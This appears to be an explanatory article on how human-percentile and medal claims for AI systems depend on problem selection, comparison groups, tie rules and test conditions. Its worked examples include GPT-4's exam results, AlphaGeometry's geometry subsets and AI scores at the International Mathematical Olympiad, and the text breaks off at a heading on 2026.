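# Human-percentile claims in AI evaluation and the problem sets behind them

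## What a human-percentile claim is made of

A human-percentile claim places an AI system's score within the distribution of scores of some group of people. Developers and journalists like these claims because a rank is easier to understand than an unfamiliar score. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) places the language model GPT-4 in the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam. According to Chen (2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*), Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached "gold-medal-level" scores in 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly world contest for secondary-school students, and a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to earn full marks there in July 2026.

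A human-percentile claim depends on five choices: which problems to count, which people to compare the system with (the reference group), what time, tools and number of attempts to allow each side (the test conditions), how to score the answers, and whether to report the result as a percentile, a medal, or a comparison with "the average expert". Headlines usually give the final result and leave out most of the rest, a gap that reporting checklists aim to fill. Changing any one of these choices can change the result substantially, even if the system stays the same.

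### Percentiles in a contest with ten problems

A percentile gives the share of a group that a score beats. Ties need a rule, and a common one splits them evenly:

percentile = 100 × (people below + half the people tied) ÷ all people

The documentation of SciPy, a widely used scientific software library, describes this rule as "often used in testing" and lists two alternatives, a "strict" rule that counts only the people below and a "weak" rule that also counts everyone tied. The three rules agree closely when there are few ties, but not on coarse scales. GPT-4 scored 5 out of 5 on AP Biology, a college-level exam for American high-school students, as do 15% of the people who take it. OpenAI chose the strict rule, to be conservative, and plotted the result at the 85th percentile. Splitting the ties would have given 92.5, and the weak rule 100.

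The choice of problems can have a much larger effect. Suppose a contest has 10 problems and 100 contestants. An AI system can read only 4 of the problems, perhaps because the others contain diagrams, and it solves 3 of those 4.

| Problems counted | People who solve fewer than 3 | People who solve exactly 3 | People who solve more than 3 | System's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 4 the system can read | 80 | 15 | 5 | 87.5 |
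| All 10 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 25 |

On the 4 readable problems, the system's percentile rank is (80 + 7.5) ÷ 100, or 87.5%. On all 10, with a zero for each problem it could not read, its rank is (20 + 5) ÷ 100, or 25%. Everyone's answers are the same in both rows. Sixty people who score below the system on the 4 problems no longer do so on all 10, and at least 50 of them score above it, because they earned points on problems it never attempted.

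Both percentiles are correct. The system ranks at the 87.5th percentile on problems it can read, and it would have placed at the 25th in the contest. A headline like "AI beats 87% of contestants" is misleading because readers will take it to be about the contest.

*Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. It used the 65 text-only questions from the 2023 exam and left out the 37 with images. GPT-4 earned 49 of the 229 marks available. The paper assumed that the missing questions were about as hard as the rest and scaled the score up to 77 out of the full 360. It then placed GPT-4 at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile, since about 70 marks put an applicant in the top 20% and about 97 in the top 10%. If the missing questions are scored as zero, as they would be for an applicant who skipped them, GPT-4 has 49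 out of 360, well below the top-20% mark.

The researchers openly assumed that questions with images were about as hard as the rest, but that looks generous. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) tested twelve configurations of recent models on 839 questions from the exams that Spanish graduates in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy sit for specialty training. The odds of a correct answer on questions with an image were about a third of the odds on other questions, even when the models received the image. These results come from newer models on a different exam, so they can't show how GPT-4 would have performed in 2023, but they do make the assumption doubtful.

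The same Spanish data point to a more general reason why the choice of problems matters. García-Hidalgo compared the share of people and the share of models that got each question right, and found a rank correlation of only 0.40. In a simulation where the same questions were hard for both and the models had a constant advantage, the correlation was 0.63. So a selection of questions that is typical for people may be untypical for a model. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about a common measure of difficulty. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, they cite evidence that the errors of people and AI systems do correlate, given a good proxy for question difficulty. A correlation of 0.40 is consistent with that view, but weak enough that changing the questions could still change the ranking.

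### Why problems go missing

A filtered subset is a problem set with some problems left out, and why they were left out affects how much their absence distorts the percentile.

Some problems are left out because the system cannot process them. A text-only model cannot read a diagram. AlphaGeometry, Google's geometry system, writes its proofs in a specialized language for Euclidean geometry, so it cannot attempt an olympiad's algebra problems. Leaving out such problems hides a weakness of the system, so it nearly always makes the system look better than it is when the claim is about the whole exam.

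Researchers sometimes exclude questions because they can't grade the answers properly or don't have enough data. Romero and colleagues dropped questions with ambiguous answer keys and questions that too few people had answered. García-Hidalgo's main comparison covers the 828 of 839 questions with complete data for both people and models. Such exclusions are mostly harmless, but they can narrow what a test measures. For example, a set that keeps only questions with short, checkable answers no longer measures the ability to write a proof or an essay.

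Sometimes a person judges a problem unsuitable, and it then matters who judges and on what grounds. Contamination is a legitimate ground, because a system may recall the answers to problems in its training data instead of working them out. OpenAI found that a minority of GPT-4's exam questions had appeared in its training data. It scored each exam again without them and reported the lower of the two results, so the filter can lower the reported score but not raise it. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a testing framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend a stricter remedy, which is to use problems that no developer has seen.

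Whatever the reason for it, a subset is fine to use when the claim names it and the human scores come from the same subset. For the invented contest, "placed at the 87.5th percentile on the four problems without diagrams" is a good description of the result. It becomes misleading if a headline drops "on the four problems without diagrams", because the percentile then appears to cover the whole contest.

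A subtler fault is to test people and systems on different questions. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found this in almost every part of SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language-understanding tasks. The best systems had overtaken its "human baseline", the measured score of people. Systems answered the full test sets, while people answered samples, in one case 3% of the questions. The organisers drew the samples at random, which avoids the bias of the ten-problem contest, but the samples were small. On BoolQ, a task of yes/no questions, people scored 89.0% on 100 questions, and the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4% on the whole test. The standard error of the human score is about three percentage points, so luck in drawing the sample could account for the entire gap.

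### Which people

A percentile also depends on who is in the comparison group. GPT-4's bar exam percentile came from approximate conversions based on February sittings. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) showed that many people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. Olympiad contestants are an unusual group for a different reason. Each country may send up to six, whatever its population, so the field includes some of the world's best young mathematicians as well as the best that a small country could find.

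Burnell and colleagues would rank systems against a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and report the percentage of them that a system outperforms. Romero and colleagues want to use the population of the whole world, whose performance they estimate by having a language model extrapolate from the groups that existing tests cover. A system that ranked in the middle of the olympiad field would presumably rank near the top of either population on the same problems.

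The meaning of "expert" varies just as much. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in experimental research, recruited 24 people with experience directly related to its tasks, paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours, and had at least two of them attempt each task. Its expert baseline is the best human attempt on each task. The better of two people drawn at random from a pool ranks, on average, two thirds of the way up that pool, so a system could outperform the typical expert and still score below the expert baseline.

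*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build other AI agents, also has two people attempt each task but keeps their attempts separate. On most tasks, the agent did worse than the stronger human attempt. Averaging the two attempts would have lowered the human baseline, and using only the weaker one would have lowered it further.

### Conditions and scoring

Burnell and colleagues ask that people and systems work under the same conditions, including the same instructions, response format and access to tools. Matching access to tools has become awkward because skilled people now work with AI. In *AppSci-Bench*, the human participants had a soft limit of four hours and could use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. In *TasteVal*, both sides had the same computing budget, time and AI model to write their code, but the people could not use AI to design experiments or interpret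 the results. Both arrangements are defensible, but they measure different things, and neither shows how the system compares with a person working without AI.

Motivation is a condition too, though researchers seldom mention it. Declerck and colleagues found that the people whose scores form SuperGLUE's human baselines were paid from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, with some rates undeclared. They suspect that low pay is one reason people did so much worse than systems on the $3.60 task. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have rerun the task at a higher wage.

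Scoring rules can also raise or lower the human baseline. On six SuperGLUE tasks, the organisers took a majority vote of five workers on each question. On another, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the baseline is an average of individual scores. If five people each answer a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. Real mistakes cluster on the same hard questions, so the actual gain is smaller. A panel's score is still harder to beat than an individual's, and a table that labels both "human" doesn't show the difference.

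The system's score has a similar problem. *AppSci-Bench* compares every human attempt with the mean of three successful runs by the agent. A failed run would not enter that mean, so the figure describes the agent's performance only when it produced something that worked. The agent still trailed the stronger human attempt on most tasks, which if anything makes the result more persuasive. If it had come out ahead, readers would need to check what counted as a successful run.

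### The olympiad and its medals

The IMO has six problems, each worth 7 points, for a total of 42. Contestants get three problems on each of two consecutive days, with four and a half hours per session. They work alone, without books, calculators or computers. They must write out proofs, and a correct final answer with no proof earns at most one point.

A medal is also a percentile claim. Under the International Mathematical Olympiad's *General Regulations*, the number of medals must not exceed half the number of contestants unless two thirds of the jury agree, and golds, silvers and bronzes must be in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. If half the contestants win medals and the ratio is exact, one contestant in twelve gets gold, one in six gets silver and one in four gets bronze. The jury, made up of the team leaders, sets the minimum score for each medal only after it knows how everyone did.

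Medal boundaries cannot match those fractions exactly, because many contestants share a score and a boundary has to fall between scores. In 2026, half of the 666 contestants would have been 333. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) reports that the jury could award 16 more medals than that or 20 fewer, and it chose the higher number, with 55 golds, 105 silvers and 189 bronzes. Since 2015, jury members have debated these options seeing only the medal counts, not the corresponding scores, so that nobody votes for the boundary that suits their own team.

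The gold-medal cutoff therefore changes from year to year. It was 24 points in 2021, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results*. The "gold-medal-level" scores of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 35 points each, exactly met the 2025 cutoff. One point fewer would have meant silver, but 35 points would have been six above the cutoff in 2024. Just before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, called medals "a fickle metric" because people and AI systems find problems hard for different reasons, while the cutoff depends only on how the people did. An AI system can win gold more easily in a year when the problems are hard for most contestants but happen to suit the system.

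A medal also doesn't show where in its band a score falls, and a lower score in one year can rank above a higher score in another. The gold cutoff in 2026 was 29 points, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Team Score Distribution* puts a contestant with 29 points at 94.1%, which counts everyone tied on that score. Counting half of those ties gives 92.9%, and counting only the people below gives 91.7%. By that last rule, a score of 35 in 2025 ranks lower, at 88.6%, because 72 of that year's 630 contestants scored 35 or more.

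## AlphaGeometry and the average gold medallist in geometry

About two of the six problems in a typical IMO are geometry problems. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared AlphaGeometry with human medallists on 30 of these problems. AlphaGeometry solved 25, while the average silver medallist scored 22.9 and the average gold medallist 25.9. The paper concluded that AlphaGeometry was approaching the level of an average gold medallist. On a later set of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, the same system scored slightly below the average bronze medallist.

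### A language with nine kinds of statement

AlphaGeometry combines a deduction engine with a language model. The engine starts from the facts given in a problem and applies fixed rules until it reaches the goal or runs out of new facts. If it gets stuck, the language model, which was trained on 100 million computer-generated theorems, suggests an extra point to add to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine tries again. Neither part works from ordinary English, so a person first has to rewrite each problem in a formal language, a step known as formalisation.

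*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) lists the language's nine basic predicates, or kinds of statement. They express that two segments are equal, that two lines are parallel or perpendicular, that three points lie on a line or four on a circle, that two angles or two ratios are equal, or that an angle or ratio has a particular value. For example, `cong a b c d` means that AB and CD have the same length.

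AlphaGeometry's language can't express many olympiad geometry problems. It can't represent inequalities, the task of finding an unknown angle, the statement that two angles add up to a third, or the path of a moving point. Trinh and colleagues could represent 75% of the IMO's geometry problems since 2000, excluding those that mix geometry with combinatorics, and used the ones they could represent as their test set, IMO-AG-30. Chervonyi and colleagues counted every geometry problem up to 2024 and put the language's coverage at 66%.

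Formalisation can also make a problem easier. Problem 1 of the 2004 IMO requires a proof that a certain point lies between B and C. The translated version that AlphaGeometry solved required only a proof that the point is on the line through B and C, a difference that Trinh and colleagues point out. Even a faithful translation leaves the system with less to do, because the translator often has to restate the problem in another form and settle ambiguities, which contestants must do themselves within the time limit.

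### Where the medal lines come from

To compare people with programs, Trinh and colleagues divided each contestant's mark on a problem by the maximum of 7, so that 4 points count as 0.57 of a problem. The average scores on the 30 problems were 19.3 for bronze medallists, 22.9 for silver, 25.9 for gold and 15.2 for all contestants. The problems come from contests between 2000 and 2022, and no contestant sat all 30, so "the average gold medallist" is a composite of different people in different years.

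A program gets 1 for a proof and 0 for anything less, while human contestants can earn partial credit. Suppose half the gold medallists solve a problem completely and the other half earn 3 points out of 7. Their average on that problem is 0.71, but it would be 0.5 if they were graded like the program. Partial credit therefore raises the human average above the average number of problems people fully solved, which makes the medal lines harder for a program to reach. The effect is probably modest for gold medallists, who averaged about 6 points out of 7 on these problems.

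Grouping contestants by overall medal favours the program, because a gold medallist may have earned the medal mainly through algebra and number theory. If the same number of golds went to the contestants with the best geometry scores, that group's average in geometry would be at least as high as the real gold medallists' and almost certainly higher. "Gold-medal level in geometry" sounds like a description of this stronger group, but the figure of 25.9 describes how well the overall gold medallists did in geometry.

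Trinh and colleagues made one comparison with the actual contest. A coach of the US olympiad team graded AlphaGeometry's proofs for 2000 and 2015, years in which it solved both geometry problems, and recommended full marks. Full marks on two problems give 14 points, which the researchers describe as enough for a medal in those years. This is the most a geometry-only program can earn from two problems, and it is 10 points below even the relatively low gold cutoff of 2021.

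### From 30 problems to all of them

AlphaGeometry2, an improved version that contributed to Google DeepMind's silver-medal score at the 2024 IMO, was tested on a larger problem set. Chervonyi and colleagues turned all 45 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 into the 50 items of IMO-AG-50, splitting some in two to suit the system's formal language. The last column below subtracts the smaller set's scores from the larger set's.

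| | IMO-AG-30 | IMO-AG-50 | The 20 added items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bronze medallist | 19.3 | 27.1 | 7.8 |
| Average silver medallist | 22.9 | 33.9 | 11.0 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 | 40.9 | 15.0 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 27 | 2 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | 30 | 42 | 12 |

The original AlphaGeometry solved 2 of the 20 added problems, while the average gold medallist earned credit for 15. Nearly all of this gap comes from AlphaGeometry's formal language, which could express only 33 of the 50 problems (66%). AlphaGeometry solved 27 of those 33, or 82%, about the same rate as on the original 30. It scored zero on the other 17 because they could not be written in the language. As a result, its position relative to human medallists fell from most of the way between silver and gold to just under bronze.

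The 20 problems the filter had removed were harder for people too. Gold medallists earned 75% of the available credit on them, compared with 86% on the 30 it kept, and bronze medallists earned 39%, compared with 64%. The medal lines on the full set are therefore lower relative to the maximum, but this made up for only a small part of what AlphaGeometry lost on the problems it could not read.

AlphaGeometry2 has new predicates for unknown angles, sums of lengths and angles, and moving points. These raised coverage from 66% to 88%, or 44 of the 50 problems. The other six involve features such as inequalities or a variable number of points. It solved 42 of the 44, but its reported score is 42 out of 50. That score counts the six problems it cannot express as failures, so it supports a claim about all IMO geometry.

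AlphaGeometry2 leads the average gold medallist by only 1.1 items out of 50. It scored 4.1 above the gold average on the original 30 items and 3 below it on the added 20. Five problems were each split into two items, which matters when the lead is this small, because AlphaGeometry2 solved both halves of all five. If each problem counted once, it would have 37 out of 45, or 82%. The gold average of 40.9 out of 50 is also 82%, although it would shift somewhat if recomputed the same way.

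The developers also knew the 50 problems when they extended the language, and they used them to choose search settings. The language models learned from computer-generated theorems, so they are unlikely to have memorised solutions, but a score on problems that guided a system's design tends to be too high. As a further check, Chervonyi and colleagues assembled 30 of the hardest problems that experts had proposed for the IMO but juries had never used. AlphaGeometry2 solved 20. They again chose only problems that the language could express, and there are no medal averages for comparison because no contestant sat these problems at an IMO.

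People also did part of the translation. When the researchers used Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to formalise the 44 expressible items, it succeeded on 33. Even if AlphaGeometry2 had solved every item Gemini translated, it would have scored at most 33 out of 50, just below the silver average of 33.9. A better translator would raise that limit, but with the tools of early 2025, the system needed human help with translation to score above the gold average.

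### The case for the subset

Trinh and colleagues had good reasons to test on a subset. General-purpose proof languages such as Lean cover much more of mathematics, but they still needed a lot of groundwork before they could describe most IMO geometry. GPT-4 could take the problems in English, but it solved none of them. Trinh and colleagues also named the topics they had left out, gave the share of problems they could represent, and published all 30 translations. They took the human scores from the same problems and called the result "only an approximate comparison with humans".

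The 30 problems also worked well for measuring progress among geometry programs. In the original paper, AlphaGeometry solved 25, the strongest alternative the researchers built solved 18, and the best earlier method solved 10. Every program was tested on the same restricted set, so leaving out inequalities gave none an obvious advantage.

The comparison with medallists is weaker because people had also earned credit on the excluded problems, as in the ten-problem contest. AlphaGeometry came close to the average gold medallist on the 30 problems, but the fuller test contradicts the broader claim that it was near that level at olympiad geometry.

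### What simpler programs score on the same 30

Other researchers soon found that much simpler programs could reach the medal lines on IMO-AG-30. AlphaGeometry's deduction engine solves 14 of the problems without the language model, close to the average contestant's 15.2. Nearly half the set can therefore be solved without adding points to the diagram.

In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) retested an algebraic technique that the mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published in 1978. Wu's method turns a problem's conditions and conclusion into polynomial equations in the points' coordinates, then checks by algebra whether the conclusion follows. Trinh and colleagues had reported that it solved 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues solved 15 with it, even though they could not translate 4 of the 30 into their software and counted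 those as unsolved. Of the 15, 14 took under five seconds each on a laptop.

Sinha and colleagues ran Wu's method alongside the deduction engine and counted a problem as solved if either succeeded. This combination solved 21 problems with a limit of five minutes each. Wu's method also solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had missed, so Wu's method and AlphaGeometry together solved 27, more than the average gold medallist. Sinha and colleagues announced this as the first AI system to outperform an IMO gold medallist at geometry. Chervonyi and colleagues later claimed that AlphaGeometry2 was the first, noting that the earlier claim rested on a subset of IMO problems. Trinh and Luong, who both co-wrote the AlphaGeometry2 paper, had created that subset with others for AlphaGeometry.

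Wu's method does not produce a proof that people can read, which is a fair objection to comparing its results with human scores. Olympiad contestants may use coordinates, but they have to write out an argument that a marker can follow.

That objection does not apply to HAGeo, the program described in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025). HAGeo keeps the deduction engine but replaces the language model with simple rules for choosing extra points. The rules favour coincidences, such as a point where three lines meet or a midpoint that lies on a circle. HAGeo solves 28 of the 30 problems on ordinary processors, making up to 4,096 attempts per problem with up to six rounds of added points in each.

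As a baseline, the researchers dropped the rules and added points at random. This solved 25 problems, the same as AlphaGeometry's published score. A program can therefore reach that score without anything like a medallist's sense of which points to add. The result does not prove that AlphaGeometry's language model was no better than chance, because the random version used a deduction engine that was about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and had some extra abilities.

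Duan and colleagues had an IMO gold medallist check HAGeo's 30-problem results by hand because they had found a mistake in AlphaGeometry's published proof for Problem 1 of 2020. One step of that proof assumes that three points lie on a line without proving it, so they credit AlphaGeometry with 24 solved problems instead of 25. One problem matters little for a comparison with the silver average, but the mistake weakens the usual assumption that a formal system's answers don't need a human marker.

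They also argue that IMO-AG-30 is too small and too easy. Users of a Chinese app for olympiad mathematics rate problems for difficulty from 1 to 7, and the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30 average 2.85. They assembled a larger set, HAGeo-409, which averages 3.47. With 2,048 attempts per problem, HAGeo solved 263 of the 409 and placing points at random solved 204. AlphaGeometry solved 177, but with a much smaller search than in its original test, so that it could run on the same machine in the same time. With 8,192 attempts, HAGeo solved 287, but only 9 of the 65 problems rated 5 or higher.

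HAGeo-409 shows more clearly where these programs fail, but it also leaves out problems that its formal language can't express. The researchers started with more than 2,000 problems and could express only about half. The benchmark has no human scores, so it cannot support a medal claim.

It is therefore hard to infer much from the medal labels. A coach can reasonably expect a student who scores at silver level in geometry to cope with an unfamiliar inequality or a three-dimensional problem, because people who are good at one kind of geometry are usually good at the others. A program that tries thousands of random points can match the student's score on the 30 problems but be unable to start on a problem outside that set.

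### Later systems and the full set

TongGeometry, from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Peking University, solved all 30 problems of the smaller set. In *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2026), its developers, Zhang, Song and colleagues, claim only that it outperforms top human competitors "on this specific dataset". In a passage quoted in Peking University's *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry* (2026), they write that they "do not claim" to surpass an average gold medallist "in geometry generally". This caution is justified because Chervonyi and colleagues list no score for TongGeometry on the full set.

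The same article reports that TongGeometry solved all 30 problems in 38 minutes on a consumer machine with 32 processor cores and one graphics card. AlphaGeometry had used 246 cores and four graphics cards to solve 25 within 90 minutes. TongGeometry and AlphaGeometry2 both have perfect scores, so the computing resources they need are one of the few differences between them that the set can still measure.

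Two later systems have solved more of the full 50 items than AlphaGeometry2. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, report 43 for SeedGeometry, another specialised solver, and 44 for their own system, InternGeometry. InternGeometry is a language model that proposes extra points and intermediate claims, sends them to a deduction engine, and uses the results to plan its next step. It was trained on 13,000 examples, compared with about 300 million for AlphaGeometry2.

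Zhao and colleagues allowed InternGeometry 256 attempts at each problem, with up to 200 steps per attempt, and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Its score of 44 therefore doesn't measure how often it solves a problem in a single attempt. Contestants also try many ideas before writing one down, though, and the deduction engine, rather than a person, identifies the successful attempt.

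InternGeometry failed on the same six problems that AlphaGeometry2's language could not express. SeedGeometry solved one of them. InternGeometry solved the two problems that AlphaGeometry2 had attempted and missed, each the last and usually hardest problem of its year. Zhao and colleagues explain that the problems still unsolved mostly require calculations beyond current geometry engines. For these specialised systems, the main obstacle to a perfect score on the full set is the same one that led to the 30-problem subset.

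## AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 to 2026

AlphaGeometry2's results on past geometry problems cover only one part of the olympiad. Since 2024, AI companies have also tried all six problems of each new exam, which largely settles which problems to count. Later arguments have been about the conditions the systems worked under and who marked their proofs. The best AI score rose from 28 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and the full 42 in 2026.

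### One point below gold

In 2024, Google DeepMind ran AlphaGeometry2 alongside AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check them. Together they solved four of the six problems and earned 28 points, one below the gold cutoff. The company called this the "silver-medal standard".

The silver-medal label described the score of 28 points accurately, even modestly. According to the International Mathematical Olympiad's results, silver medals in 2024 went to scores from 22 to 28, and only 58 of the 609 contestants scored higher than 28. The olympiad's own percentages, which count ties in full, put 28 points at 90.5% that year. In 2025, 28 was the lowest silver score, and the olympiad lists it at 76.7%.

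The scoring also slightly disadvantaged the AI systems. They earned 28 points for four complete proofs and nothing on the other two problems, and a single point of partial credit would have meant gold. Contestants often earn such points. The International Mathematical Olympiad's team results show that one Japanese silver medallist in 2024 had three full solutions and 2 points for an incomplete Problem 2. A system that produces either a finished formal proof or nothing has little chance of earning partial credit.

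But the conditions were much easier than a contestant's. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, acknowledge that experts had to translate the 2024 problems into formal languages and that the computation took two to three days. The blogger Simon Willison quotes Google DeepMind's earlier statement that the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others.

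At least one of the four AI solutions took far longer than the four and a half hours of a contest session, so the systems could have finished at most three problems within the limit, for 21 points. That is a bronze score, one point below silver. If only the quickest solution had met the deadline, they would have scored 7 points and won no medal. "Silver-medal standard" was a fair description of the finished proofs, but the systems could not have won silver under the exam's time limit.

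### Forty-six people on 35 points

In 2025, an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an unreleased OpenAI model each solved the first five problems and scored 35, the gold cutoff. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) and other news reports said that 67 of 630 human contestants won gold, but the official table lists 72 gold medallists. Of those, 26 scored above 35 and the other 46 scored exactly 35.

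Because so many contestants tied at 35, the percentile for that score depends noticeably on how ties are counted. It is 88.6 if only contestants with lower scores count, 92.2 if half of the tied contestants count too, and 95.9 if all of them do. Either company could truthfully have claimed a place in the top 5% or in the top 12%.

The AI systems' gold-level label also depended on the tie at 35 points. Gold medals are meant to go to about one contestant in twelve, which would have been 52 or 53 people. The jury could not split the group on 35 points, so it had to award either 26 golds or 72. It chose 72, the number closer to the target, which was the largest share of golds since 1981. Every alternative formula that Myers tested would also have given 72, so the jury wasn't being unusually generous. But if eight more contestants had reached 35, the closer number would have been 26. The cutoff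 would then have been 36, and both AI systems would have had silver-level scores for the same proofs.

### Who marked the proofs

Both scores were exactly on the cutoff, so losing one mark on any of the five proofs would have put either score below it. Olympiad solutions are marked through a process called coordination, which Evan Chen, a US team coach who was a coordinator in 2024 and 2025, describes in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025), a post on his blog, vEnhance. Before the exam, the organisers set a marking scheme for each problem that covers the typical kinds of partial progress. Each country's leaders then review their own students' solutions and agree on the marks with the coordinators.

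Google DeepMind had olympiad coordinators grade Gemini's proofs, and Luong and Lockhart write that the coordinators used the same criteria as for students. OpenAI had not entered, and according to Courthouse News (2025), three former IMO medallists independently graded each of its model's proofs. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, two days before Google DeepMind.

In *IMO 2025* (2025), a volunteer grader objects that one company announced its AI result within an hour of the students receiving their medals. According to the grader, employees of another company then took laptops to graders at a dinner and asked them to mark proofs on the spot. The grader calls any claim that AI solutions were "officially graded" a misrepresentation at best, because consulting a few individual coordinators is not the same as going through the olympiad's full process.

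These complaints arose because there were no agreed rules for AI entries. The grader wanted published test conditions, set by someone outside the AI companies. The dispute also became known outside mathematics contests. According to minutes from the International Olympiad in Informatics (2025), the equivalent contest for programming, a committee member cited the "immense backlash" at the IMO as a warning after colleagues learned that some AI companies had already been invited to compete on site.

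The complaint about the word "officially" is reasonable but gives little reason to doubt the scores. The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, publicly confirmed Google DeepMind's 35 points. Both companies also published their proofs, so any mathematician could look for mistakes. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares the two sets of proofs with human solutions and describes the proofs for the five solved problems as free of logical gaps.

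A contestant who scores zero on a problem has that zero published, but a company that never entered can withhold a bad result. Published proofs can't show whether it would have done so. A list of announced AI scores therefore looks better than the full list would, though this doesn't make any single announced score wrong.

### Changed conditions

Terence Tao, a mathematician and former IMO gold medallist, raised the broader objection that what an AI system can do depends on how people test it, as the mathematician Emily Riehl reports in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. In his example, a team of students gets several days, a leader who rewrites the problems in a more convenient form, and permission to work together and hand in only their best solution. Students who would normally miss a bronze medal might then reach gold without knowing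 any more mathematics.

The 2024 run illustrates Tao's argument, since people translated the problems for the system and it had no time limit. In 2025, the companies addressed much of that argument. Axios reports that OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no internet access or other tools. Gemini also worked within the time limit, and it read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, so it didn't need a translator.

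An AI system's Olympiad result may involve the equivalent of teamwork. Riehl notes that developers often have a model write many solutions and then select the strongest, which is like letting several students work separately and submit only the best attempt. Luong and Lockhart write that Deep Think explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before it answers.

A time limit restricts a program much less than a person. A contestant has 270 minutes for the three problems in a session, an average of 90 minutes each. A company can start all three at once, run many copies of its model on each, and still finish within the limit. Measuring the work behind an answer therefore requires knowing the amount of computing as well as the time. Dolinar said that the olympiad could not validate how much computing was used, whether people had helped, or whether the results were reproducible.

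Luong and Lockhart disclose two other kinds of help. Gemini's instructions included general tips on how to approach IMO problems, and the company gave it access to a selected collection of good solutions to mathematics problems. The announcement does not make clear whether Gemini used the collection only in training or could also consult it during the exam. Using it only in training would resemble the way contestants prepare, but consulting it during the exam would be like bringing a book, which contestants may not do.

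### The same exam with public models

MathArena, a project that tests AI models on new mathematics contests, gave the 2025 problems to models that were already publicly available in the week when two companies announced gold-level scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but no model scored above 13 points, according to Tomorrow's World Today (2025), and the bronze cutoff was 19.

The public models also had generous conditions. As Epoch AI explains, MathArena collected four answers to each problem, each chosen from 32 candidates in a knockout contest judged by the model itself, for a total of 128 attempts per problem. Selecting from many attempts, at least by this method, evidently wasn't enough for Gemini 2.5 Pro to reach a gold-medal score.

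Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have done much better with another method. Epoch AI mentions a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who reported a full gold-level score from the model without further training, using a different program to manage its attempts. At least one version of that set-up suggested induction for Problem 1 and coordinate geometry for Problem 2, hints that no contestant gets. Even so, the jump from 13 points to 35 with the same model is a striking example of what Tao described.

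Accounts of MathArena's test differ on what counts as solving a problem. Riehl writes that none of the public models produced a completely correct solution. Epoch AI credits Gemini 2.5 Pro with solving Problem 3, based on the best of its four answers.

### Five manageable problems and a brutal one

Epoch AI's main criticism of the 2025 result is that the exam had unusually few hard problems. An IMO usually has two easy problems, two medium ones and two hard ones. Epoch AI uses Evan Chen's difficulty ratings, in which a very easy olympiad problem gets 5 and a "brutal" one gets 50. In 2025, the first five problems were rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and Problem 6 was rated 50. Since 2000, only one other IMO has had at least five problems rated 25 or lower.

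Both AI systems solved every problem rated 25 or lower and failed Problem 6, which was rated 50. No problem was rated between 25 and 50, so the exam could not show where in that range their limit lay. Human contestants found Problem 6 nearly as hard. Only 6 of the 630 solved it fully, and 55 others earned partial credit, according to Willison.

Earlier systems had already solved problems in the difficulty range that the 2025 gold-level results did not cover. In May 2025, Google reported that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from that year's US olympiad. AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. The silver-level score of 2024 therefore included a harder problem than any solved for the gold-level scores of 2025.

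However, these ratings describe how hard a problem is for people, and MathArena's results show that they can be misleading for models. No public model solved Problem 1, the easiest on Evan Chen's scale, although Gemini 2.5 Pro solved Problem 3, rated 25. Problem 1 asks about lines that cover a triangle of points. A person can see, and write in one sentence, that removing one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, but the experimental models proved this with paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI argues convincingly that the exam provided little information about the range from 25 to 50, but a model's abilities may not follow that scale.

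Epoch AI sees a real advance in reliability. The experimental models had one submission per problem, and all five of their proofs were correct. The proofs were in ordinary language, which a computer could not simply check, so the models had to meet human standards of rigour. This is more impressive than solving the same problems once in several tries, although either result would earn the same medal.

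### Full marks in 2026

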